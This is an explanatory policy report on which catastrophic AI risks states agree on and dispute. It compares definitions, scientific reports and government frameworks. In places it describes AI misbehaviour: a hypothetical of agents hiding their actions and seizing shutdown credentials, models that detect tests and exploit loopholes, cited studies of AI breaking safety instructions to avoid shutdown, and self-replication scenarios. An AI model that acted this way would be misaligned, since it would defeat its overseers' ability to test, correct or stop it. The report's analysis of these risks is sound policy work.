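# Which catastrophic AI risks states agree on and which they dispute

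## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and what does it mean for states to agree on one?

A catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential systems such as water and electricity, or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. Most discussion concerns general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and especially the most capable models, known as frontier models. Since 2023, governments have discussed these risks at international summits, at the United Nations and, less often, in direct talks between the United States and China, even as they compete over the technology. They readily agree on some dangers but dispute others because what one state considers a safeguard, another considers the threat.

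### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Governments have no shared threshold for catastrophic AI risk. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on companies that train frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

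The UK's threshold is much higher than California's. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) is a public list of emergencies for planners, in which officials score each emergency on five levels of impact. The indicators for the top level, "catastrophic", are more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or a cost in the tens of billions of pounds. An incident that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but, on deaths alone, only level three, "moderate", in the UK. Researchers often mean something far larger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the term for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A study for the research organisation RAND by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean events that could significantly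 harm or set back civilisation across the world.

Much of this spread comes from what each definition is for. California's legislators needed a threshold for when a company must assess and disclose a danger, and 50 deaths is a sensible one for that purpose, though an earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. British officials use their scale to decide what stockpiles and response teams the country needs. China's scale does not use death counts. The framework that its cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025 has five levels of AI risk, up to "extremely serious", based on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it runs, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards.

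Counting deaths from a single event also works badly for harm that builds up slowly. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) separates acute risks, which are sudden events, from chronic risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over years. The government assesses chronic risks, which include climate change and the evolving impact of AI, by a separate method. A different official register covers AI on its own and includes loss-of-control scenarios, as a minister, Dan Jarvis, confirmed in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A population that gradually lost the means to remove its rulers might never suffer an incident with 50 casualties. For that reason, the definition at the start of this section includes lasting loss of self-government, which is probably the part governments would find hardest to agree to.

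Official definitions also show whose conduct a government has in mind. California's legislators excluded any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This may be legal caution more than politics, since a state legislature has little power over the federal government, but it means that lawful federal use of AI in war or surveillance cannot count as a catastrophic risk, however much harm it does. In China, the researcher Wang Yingchun wrote in a commentary reported by China Daily that the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Foreign governments would readily sign up to only the last of these aims.

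### Eight categories

Researchers have no standard way to categorize catastrophic AI risks, and Chin calls the categories in the existing literature fairly subjective. The eight categories below are the ones that recur in arguments between governments.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is hard or impossible. For example, AI agents running a company's data centres might conceal part of what they do and, by the time the staff notice, hold the credentials the staff need to shut them down. Chin separates sudden loss of control from a gradual kind. The gradual kind could happen if people kept handing over decisions until nobody could take them back.

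The meaning of "loss of control" can shift between languages. Li Qiang, a Chinese scholar of military law, found no established definition in Chinese literature when he wrote the entry in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University. He proposes that control is lost when a system fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition would cover an ordinary malfunction. The 2025 Chinese framework also uses "loss of control" for the risk that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Two delegations could therefore endorse action against loss of control with different dangers in mind.

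Autonomous replication means an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. A system might use stolen passwords to rent servers, pay for them with stolen money and install copies there, so deleting any one copy would achieve little. Replication makes control much harder to regain, but it differs from loss of control because engineers might still find and remove every copy.

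With biological and chemical weapons, the worry is uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from AI. A small group with some laboratory training but no expert might get a model to explain, step by step, why its attempts to grow a pathogen keep failing. In a cyberattack, AI may find the weak points, write the malicious code or run the whole operation. The UK's 2026 National Risk Register includes a cyberattack scenario, though AI is not essential to it. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes it, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive malware, the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery takes several months. British officials rate the scenario as moderate. They also note that AI can automate attacks and lower the barrier to entry.

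Military AI includes weapons and software that advises commanders. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A catastrophe could also happen without such a weapon. For example, one side's warning system could wrongly classify an exercise as an attack, and the other side's software could recommend a response to the resulting movements before any officer had checked the original alarm.

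The other three categories threaten political life more directly than people's survival. AI surveillance is the use of AI to identify, track and analyse people on a large scale. A government could match camera footage of a protest against phone and payment records and list everyone present by that evening. This would be catastrophic in the sense used here if it made organised opposition permanently impossible. Disinformation could destabilise a government if, on the eve of an election, thousands of automated accounts spread forged recordings of officials appearing to admit to fraud, and neither side then accepted the result. Power concentration is the use of AI by a small group, company or government to gain power that others can no longer check. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse an unlawful order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems built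 to obey only that leader would no longer face the risk of refusal.

### Who takes part

The United States and China matter most. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, calls them the world's only AI superpowers in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). The European Union matters chiefly because it makes binding rules, and the United Kingdom because it began the AI summits and has strong expertise in testing models. Russia has few frontier models but a large military and a veto in the UN Security Council. India and other developing countries mostly use models built by companies elsewhere, and many want access to the technology as much as protection from it. These governments meet at the AI summits (Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025, then India) and at the United Nations, where nearly every state has a seat. The United States and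 China also hold occasional talks with each other.

### Words, rules and conduct

Two states can "agree" on a danger in several senses, and much confusion comes from mistaking the weakest for the strongest.

States agree in words when they name the same danger in a declaration or report. In Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but the statement did not oblige either country to dismantle any weapons.

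States agree in rules when they adopt laws, standards or treaty duties against the same danger. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years, and the treaty had no inspectors who might have detected it.

States agree in conduct when they give something up, report incidents or accept checks because of the danger. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. This kind of agreement can also lapse, as it did when the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

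States manage different risks by different means, so not every risk has to pass through these stages in order. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey, gives most attention to bilateral agreements for nuclear war and to international communities of experts for asteroid impact. Statements can still be significant. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and according to Sullivan, who was in office at the time, that statement took more than a year to negotiate. But a government can list a risk and still rank it far below others. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the Chinese framework, which is not binding, and observe that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI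 rules.

Agreeing on conduct looks especially hard for AI. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, whereas it is harder to count algorithms or establish everything a given algorithm can do. Nuclear inspectors can also distinguish fairly clearly between power stations and bombs. The same AI model may speed up medical research and help someone to kill, so an inspector who found it would learn little about its owner's intentions.

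### When agreement should come easily

Rival states share some of these fears and dispute others. A plausible working explanation is that agreement is easier when no government wants the capability, when the harm would affect everyone, when states can name the danger without accusing any government, and when the remedy would not weaken one side more than another.

Governments rarely renounce a tool that their own armies or police intend to use. A state has little to lose by condemning AI systems that no one can control, because no one benefits from them. Autonomous weapons are harder to renounce because militaries want them. A state's view of a technology can also depend on who holds it. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that no leading nation welcomes powerful models that non-state actors (people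 or groups not acting for a government, such as terrorist organisations or criminal gangs) could use against critical infrastructure. That is surely right, but several of these nations have hacking units of their own.

When states are all exposed to a risk, they are not tempted to let a rival suffer from it. An engineered pathogen would cross borders regardless of the politics of the country where it first appeared. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar case about online crime and sabotage, arguing that China, the United States and the United Kingdom each have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any gang or terrorist group. A disinformation campaign, by contrast, usually has one target, and another government may welcome the result.

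Whether states agree on a risk can also depend on whom they blame for it. Sullivan's list of threats that Washington and Beijing should discuss includes cyberattacks, new bioweapons, lethal drones and "disinformation campaigns that destabilise governments and societies". He attributes all four to non-state actors such as terrorists, although the list seems broad enough to cover the most contested subjects. If he had written that states run disinformation campaigns, the item would have become an accusation, and the other side would have had good reason to strike it out.

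A proposed remedy can prevent agreement even when everything else favours it. Two states that both fear AI-assisted bioweapons could test models for that ability together. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that evaluating CBRN capabilities involves sensitive national-security information, which could leak to the other party. Limits on training raise a different problem because they might lock in one country's lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests keeping the remedy narrow. He argues that measures confined to the most advanced models threaten American policy less than society-wide regulation would, so they are more likely to win American support.

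Another plausible explanation is that governments borrowed the AI industry's list of dangers, and agree about them because someone has found a way to measure them. Chin chose to study CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because the leading AI companies already test their models for these dangers. The companies' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, treats much the same set as its area of consensus. Both explanations predict agreement on bioweapons, so that agreement is not evidence for one over the other.

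Cyberattacks are a better test because companies measure AI's ability to carry them out, but states want that ability and use it against each other. If measurement produces agreement, rivals should accept limits on AI-driven hacking about as readily as limits on AI-assisted bioweapons. If the four conditions matter more, states should condemn hacking by criminals and say little about their own. The working explanation would also be weakened if states adopted binding rules against one another's surveillance or military AI while the capability remained useful to them. The same would be true if they failed even to name a danger that nobody wants, that threatens everyone, and that can be reduced without burdening some states more than others.

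## What do the two international scientific reports on AI agree on?

Two international reports come closest to a common scientific account of AI's dangers. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, and a panel of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly published a preliminary report in July. Both reports treat cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control as serious risks. The UN report also describes surveillance and concentrated power as dangers, and neither has a chapter in the Safety Report. Governments did not write or approve either report, so the two show what scientists from rival countries can agree on, which may be more than their governments would accept.

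### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat, according to a summary by the policy research institute IISD. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

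More than 30 people write the text. Specialists comment on early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, nominated the panel's members. The members give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to do with it. Bengio and colleagues say the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any supporting government.

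Government delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, so each government has accepted the wording. No government has accepted the Safety Report in this way. A single delegation therefore cannot delete an unwelcome finding, but a minister can praise the report and later reject any part of it without breaking a promise.

The consensus is therefore a judgement by scientists about what the evidence supports. Under principles the UK government (2024) published, the writers should work towards agreement and explain where and why experts disagree, and they may record dissenting views. IISD lists shaping the report's scope among the panel's tasks, so government nominees may have more influence over which subjects the report covers than over its findings.

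### What the 2026 edition finds

The 2026 edition has eight chapters on risk, in three groups. "Malicious use" covers AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. "Malfunctions" covers unreliable systems and loss of control. "Systemic risks", meaning the effects of widespread use on society, covers jobs and human autonomy. Some of these risks, such as fraud and unreliable advice, would rarely be catastrophic.

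The International AI Safety Report concludes that AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-linked attackers already use them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and defenders can use the same ability to fix their own systems. The report says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

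The reports conclude that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Those tests do not establish that a novice could succeed. Someone with good instructions still needs materials and equipment, and the reports describe it as difficult to judge how much these needs still hold people back.

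In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as content that people write. Researchers have also documented cases of manipulation outside the laboratory, but it was not yet widespread when the edition came out.

On loss of control, the writers judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They were more immediately worried that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could test a model, find nothing alarming and release it, only for the model to behave differently with real users.

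The writers acknowledge that the evidence behind these chapters is uneven. They have solid data on software vulnerabilities and AI-generated media, but rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. They used only research published before December 2025, and test results in this field can be out of date within months.

### Why the 2026 edition covers less

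The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team narrowed the scope because careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN panel.

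Bengio's team could also cite its original mandate to justify the Safety Report's narrower focus. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley put particular emphasis on misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier of AI, although it also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. The team left the wider subjects to the UN panel, but that panel had no members when the Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February, as newpages.asia reported in *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*.

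The missing chapters are therefore weak evidence that governments disagreed about those subjects. Bengio mentions "extensive consultation" before the change but does not say who asked for what. The team also chose its subjects partly because scientists are unsure about them, so a chapter on a subject does not show that governments agree on it.

Surveillance and power concentration are harder to classify. In his foreword to the report, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, includes "concentration of power" among the challenges that the edition reviews, alongside labour markets and human autonomy. Labour markets and human autonomy have chapters, but concentration of power does not. India's reliance on foreign models may be why its minister raised the subject.

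### China took part and the United States withheld its backing

The United States supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition names, did not respond to a request for comment. Officials may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The second explanation fits the timing, but it is a guess.

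The refusal is weak evidence of American scientists' views, since the writing team includes researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the text.

China has nominated a member of the advisory panel from the beginning. Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee. Two of the 2026 edition's senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. However, no Chinese company appears among the industry reviewers, so the firms that would have to apply any lessons in China had no visible part in the work.

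### How the UN panel differs

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States and China and one each from Russia, Iran and Israel. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

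In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members group their findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing and child safety
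- management, governance and reliability

The panel's report leaves out military AI because the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters. The members take this to rule out military uses of chemical and biological technology too, so in that area they cover only terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. The Safety Report has no chapter on military AI either. Together, the two reports cover non-state groups seeking pathogens in much more detail than armies seeking autonomous weapons.

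The 40 members say in their disclaimer that they reached a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the launch, calling the text "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The disclaimer is the safer guide to how much they agreed, since 40 people wrote the text in about six weeks. Ressa also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which pulled the text towards the centre.

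The panel also made no recommendations, which let it avoid the hardest part of any agreement. Bengio told reporters that policy advice would have politicised its work. Chinese and American scientists can both accept that AI makes hacking easier, because this commits neither country to inspections or limits on training.

### Where the two reports overlap

The two reports agree most closely on how little anyone can measure about AI's risks. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose bad policies and governments that wait may act too late. Both warn that models can recognise when they are being tested, so good results may be misleading. They also note that when companies do the testing, outsiders depend on what those companies disclose.

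The reports also agree on the main dangers from misuse, though the UN panel wrote months later and had newer evidence, which explains part of the difference in tone. The panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also cites CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The best models in 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

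The UN panel is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. It writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but lists the subject as a gap in the evidence because the extent of the danger remains "poorly understood". Much like the Safety Report, the panel takes the danger seriously without claiming to know its size.

The reports differ more sharply on loss of control. The International AI Safety Report stated in February that current systems could not yet pose this risk. The United Nations panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more independence, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately. It cites laboratory studies in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The two positions are compatible, since a risk can grow before it becomes serious, but a government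 that wanted to delay action would find more support in the February report.

The UN panel uses the word "catastrophic" loosely. Its members warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", giving the example of private individuals who misuse AI for fraud, hacking, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. An engineered pandemic would do far more harm than fraud, but the panel sets no threshold of deaths or damage, so its members may have agreed on the sentence while picturing different events.

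### Where the UN panel goes further

The panel devotes a domain to human rights, information and democracy, and describes three ways AI-generated content can damage public life. People may gradually lose the ability to tell true from false. Liars may dismiss genuine evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Automated accounts may create a false appearance of public agreement.

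The panel's members present the erosion of shared reality as a main finding and support it with experiments on persuasion. In one line of research, further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to its instructions added as much as 27%. Raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from such models to be probable misinformation, yet false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. The evidence for the finding is incomplete, because these experiments show that AI can shift opinions in a controlled setting but not that it has broken any society's shared sense of reality. The panel itself lists the path from individual conversations to effects on society as a gap in the evidence.

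The members write that AI enables governments and businesses to monitor whole populations individually and to control society more closely. They also warn that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". As evidence of this concentration, they report that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China 15%, and that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. These figures show that a few actors hold most of the capability, but the warning about authoritarian rule also depends on what those actors might do with it.

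Scientists from China, Russia, Iran and the United States could put their names to these passages partly because they contain no accusations against anyone in particular. The panel names the countries that own the computers but doesn't name any government that abuses surveillance. A case study of election interference describes robocalls that imitated a sitting head of state's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary election, but it omits the country. This fits the idea that states, or in this case their scientists, agree more easily on a danger when they can describe it without blaming anyone.

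The two reports agree partly because some of the same experts worked on both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the Safety Report and sit on the UN panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report several times, including for the evidence dilemma. The passages on surveillance and power are more informative, because the panel's wider membership accepted them even though the Safety Report had no chapter on those topics to copy.

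Readers can still choose which findings to emphasise. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a long and favourable summary from the Shanghai university, covers loss of control, cyberattacks and misinformation, but not surveillance or authoritarian capture. It discusses concentration in terms of monopoly profits, cultural uniformity and the dependence of poorer countries. The omitted subjects are the ones the Chinese government would find most awkward, though one university's summary is not Chinese policy.

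When governments met in Geneva in July to discuss the panel's findings, the United States took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its representative, Katie Strickland, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Union's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

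## Which risks do governments name in their own rules and frameworks?

The UN panel's scientific findings don't commit anyone to act. Governments' own documents are better evidence of what they mean to do, because officials have to choose which dangers to name and then tell companies or agencies how to respond. Four such documents, from China, the European Union, the US federal government and California, all cover cyberattacks, the only risk they share. Three of them also cover loss of control and biological and chemical weapons, and none lists power concentration.

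### Four lists

China has the longest list of risks, set out in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to Sheehan and Singer. The framework divides risks into three classes, according to SESEC. Inherent risks are flaws in models and data, application risks come from how people use AI, and derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as job losses and demand for energy. Examples range from models that make things up to "AI self-awareness", according to the Geopolitechs commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

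The Chinese drafters also suggest countermeasures for these risks. To keep people in control, they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. To stop terrorists learning about weapons, they suggest removing sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. But this would not stop a model from looking up such material in outside documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, which the drafters themselves warn terrorists could use.

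They also warn that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy, closer assessment of security flaws, unsatisfying. Still, the warning concerns a practice that Chinese companies have embraced and their government generally supports, so the dangers Chinese officials list do not all come from abroad.

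TC260, the standards committee behind the framework, published the first edition in September 2024 to promote consensus among governments, companies and others, according to the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). It issued a third edition in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. The table below uses the 2025 edition.

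The European Union's list is much shorter. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives them a way to comply. Chin lists the code's four systemic risks as cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code. Under this framework, the developer identifies the risks its model might pose, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable.

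The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, requires officials to measure only one danger in a model, its "advanced cyber capabilities". Trump told agencies to strengthen the defences of government computers, set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computer systems. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had said the most powerful models might help people develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as carry out cyberattacks. Chin notes that older American guidance described what makes an AI system trustworthy and did not prescribe any types of risk.

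California's Senate Bill 53 is a useful fourth case because it regulates frontier models in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Its definition of catastrophic risk, described earlier, covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control.

### What the table shows

In the table, "named" means the drafters list the risk in roughly the sense this report gives it. "Another sense" means they use related words for a different harm or a different culprit. "Absent" means only that they do not list the risk in that document, and the government may still address it elsewhere. For instance, AI surveillance is absent from the European code, but the AI Act itself restricts some of it. The quotations in the Chinese row come from Sheehan and Singer, Geopolitechs and Chin, and those in the European row from Chin.

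| Document | Loss of control | Autonomous replication | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Military AI | AI surveillance | Disinformation | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Named: humans "retain the final decision-making authority" | No entry of its own | Named: terrorists may "acquire relevant knowledge" | Named: "cyberspace risks" | Another sense: "missile weapons" | Another sense: "leakage of personal data" | Named: "deepfake proliferation" | Absent |
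| EU: Code of Practice, four systemic risks (2025) | Named: "loss of control" | Only as part of loss of control | Named: "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" | Named: "cyber offense" | Absent | Absent | Another sense: "harmful manipulation" | Absent |
| US: executive order (June 2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent, though the 2025 plan names it | Named: "advanced cyber capabilities" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
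| California: Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Named: a model evades its developer or user | Absent | Named: expert-level help with a weapon | Named: an attack without meaningful human supervision | Absent; excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" | Absent, with the same exclusion | Absent | Absent |

All four governments name cyberattacks. Three name loss of control, and three name biological and chemical weapons. Only China plainly names disinformation. No government lists autonomous replication separately. METR's sample framework places it under loss of control, alongside attempts by a model to gain power. Only China lists military AI and surveillance, though in a different sense.

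Cyberattacks top the list, even though all the larger powers hack one another. A government gives up little by naming a danger if it names only other people's conduct. Trump's order directs prosecutors against anyone who uses AI to enter a computer "without authorization" and refers to "external threats" to American systems, but nothing in it restrains American hacking. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks, decide which models are dangerous enough to need special treatment. The order is consistent with governments condemning hacking by criminals and saying little about their own hacking, although a list of risks is weak evidence of whether they would accept limits.

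The count depends heavily on which document represents each government. If the 2025 AI Action Plan replaced the June order, all four governments would name biological and chemical weapons. The choice of Chinese document matters just as much. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, China's official arms control white paper mentions the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but does not address other AI-driven weapons risks or cyber misuse. If that paper replaced the framework, the four lists would have no danger in common.

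### Two doubtful cells

The European entry for disinformation is "another sense" because harmful manipulation and disinformation are different, though they often occur together. A company could test for manipulation by measuring how far its model shifts volunteers' opinions, and a model could fail that test by changing many minds with accurate but carefully chosen facts. A forgery that nobody believed would be disinformation but would manipulate no one. A more generous reader could count the entry as "named", because a company trying to prevent mass manipulation would also catch most disinformation campaigns. Even then, only two of the four governments would name the danger.

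China's entry for military AI is doubtful for another reason. Chinese drafters mention weapons, including missiles, but they worry that extremists might learn how to build them. Diplomats worry about armies using AI, for example to choose targets, and the entry does not cover that. "Absent" would also be a defensible code, but "another sense" seems better because a delegate could point to the entry and claim, with some justification, that the framework already covers AI and weapons.

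### Do governments converge on four risks?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has made the most ambitious claim about agreement between governments. Its report, launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026, identifies four extreme risks that recur in policy frameworks around the world:

- cyberattacks that AI systems automate, including threats to nuclear command
- help with biological and chemical weapons
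- persuasion and manipulation on a mass scale
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which co-hosted the launch, presented them as the risks that "nobody disputes".

The claim holds up well for two of the four risks. Every government in the table names cyberattacks, and every one names biological and chemical weapons if the 2025 American plan counts. American officials have also addressed biological and chemical weapons in dealings with China. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP.

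Even so, the group's cyber category is wider than the one governments use. The summary by ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that co-hosted the launch, includes the use of AI in nuclear early-warning systems, because commanders with less time to decide might make a catastrophic mistake. None of the four documents mentions this danger, which comes from a state's own military. A government could therefore accept the category but reject some of the risks the group includes in it.

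The claim that nobody disputes these risks is weaker for loss of control. China, the EU, California and a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal all name it, but Trump's order does not. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, points out that policymakers who use the phrase have no shared and usable understanding of what it means. GCSP itself calls loss of control the most debated of the four risks and the hardest to define.

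Mass persuasion is the risk that fits least well under a shared heading. Neither Trump's order nor California's definition includes it, and the 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST, the US standards agency, remove references to misinformation from its risk guidance. European officials worry about manipulation of voters and decision-makers, while Chinese regulators care most about political content. Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing would probably disagree about which cases count as mass persuasion.

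The group acknowledges that governments use different terms, such as existential, frontier and catastrophic risks, but argues that the underlying concerns converge. To show this, its researchers reasonably translated many vocabularies into one, as any comparison must, including the table above. But differences between governments are most likely to disappear at this step. If a Chinese rule on political content and a European rule on manipulation both become "persuasion", the comparison will show agreement even if the governments disagree.

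GCSP's evidence for convergence also mixes governments with other bodies. It credits the United Arab Emirates with a frontier risk framework that belongs to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Some of its Chinese evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which are not regulators. It also counts bills before the US Congress and state legislatures, many of which never become law. GCSP says that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, whereas the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) describes both countries as still "developing legislative approaches". South Korea's AI Framework Act is law, but Brazil's position is less clear from these two accounts.

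India is even harder to place on either side. GCSP notes that India has issued guidance, but that India and many other countries of the global South focus on who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. An Indian official could agree that all four dangers are real and still consider exclusion from the technology a bigger problem.

### Three instruments

Governments agree on more than the names of risks if they also use similar tools to manage them. The Strategic Foresight Group says governments are converging on computing thresholds, tests before release and incident reporting. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, argued that countries could build common standards on these tools.

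A computing threshold identifies models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. GCSP describes a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations in South Korea's law, in China's standards and in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the US House published in June 2026. GCSP proposes a band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷.

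The agreement is looser than it appears. The upper end of the band is ten times the lower. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would have duties in Europe but fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ elsewhere. China's threshold is also uncertain. SESEC describes how Framework 2.0 grades risk, as do Sheehan and Singer, and neither account mentions a computing threshold. GCSP may have been referring to a different standard from the same committee.

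Trump's order covers models based on their hacking ability rather than computing power. Officials will develop classified benchmarks for this ability, and the NSA's director will use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Hacking ability is arguably a better measure of danger than computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. But because the benchmarks are secret, no other government can check whether its own threshold matches, so a computing threshold is a much better basis for an agreement between rivals.

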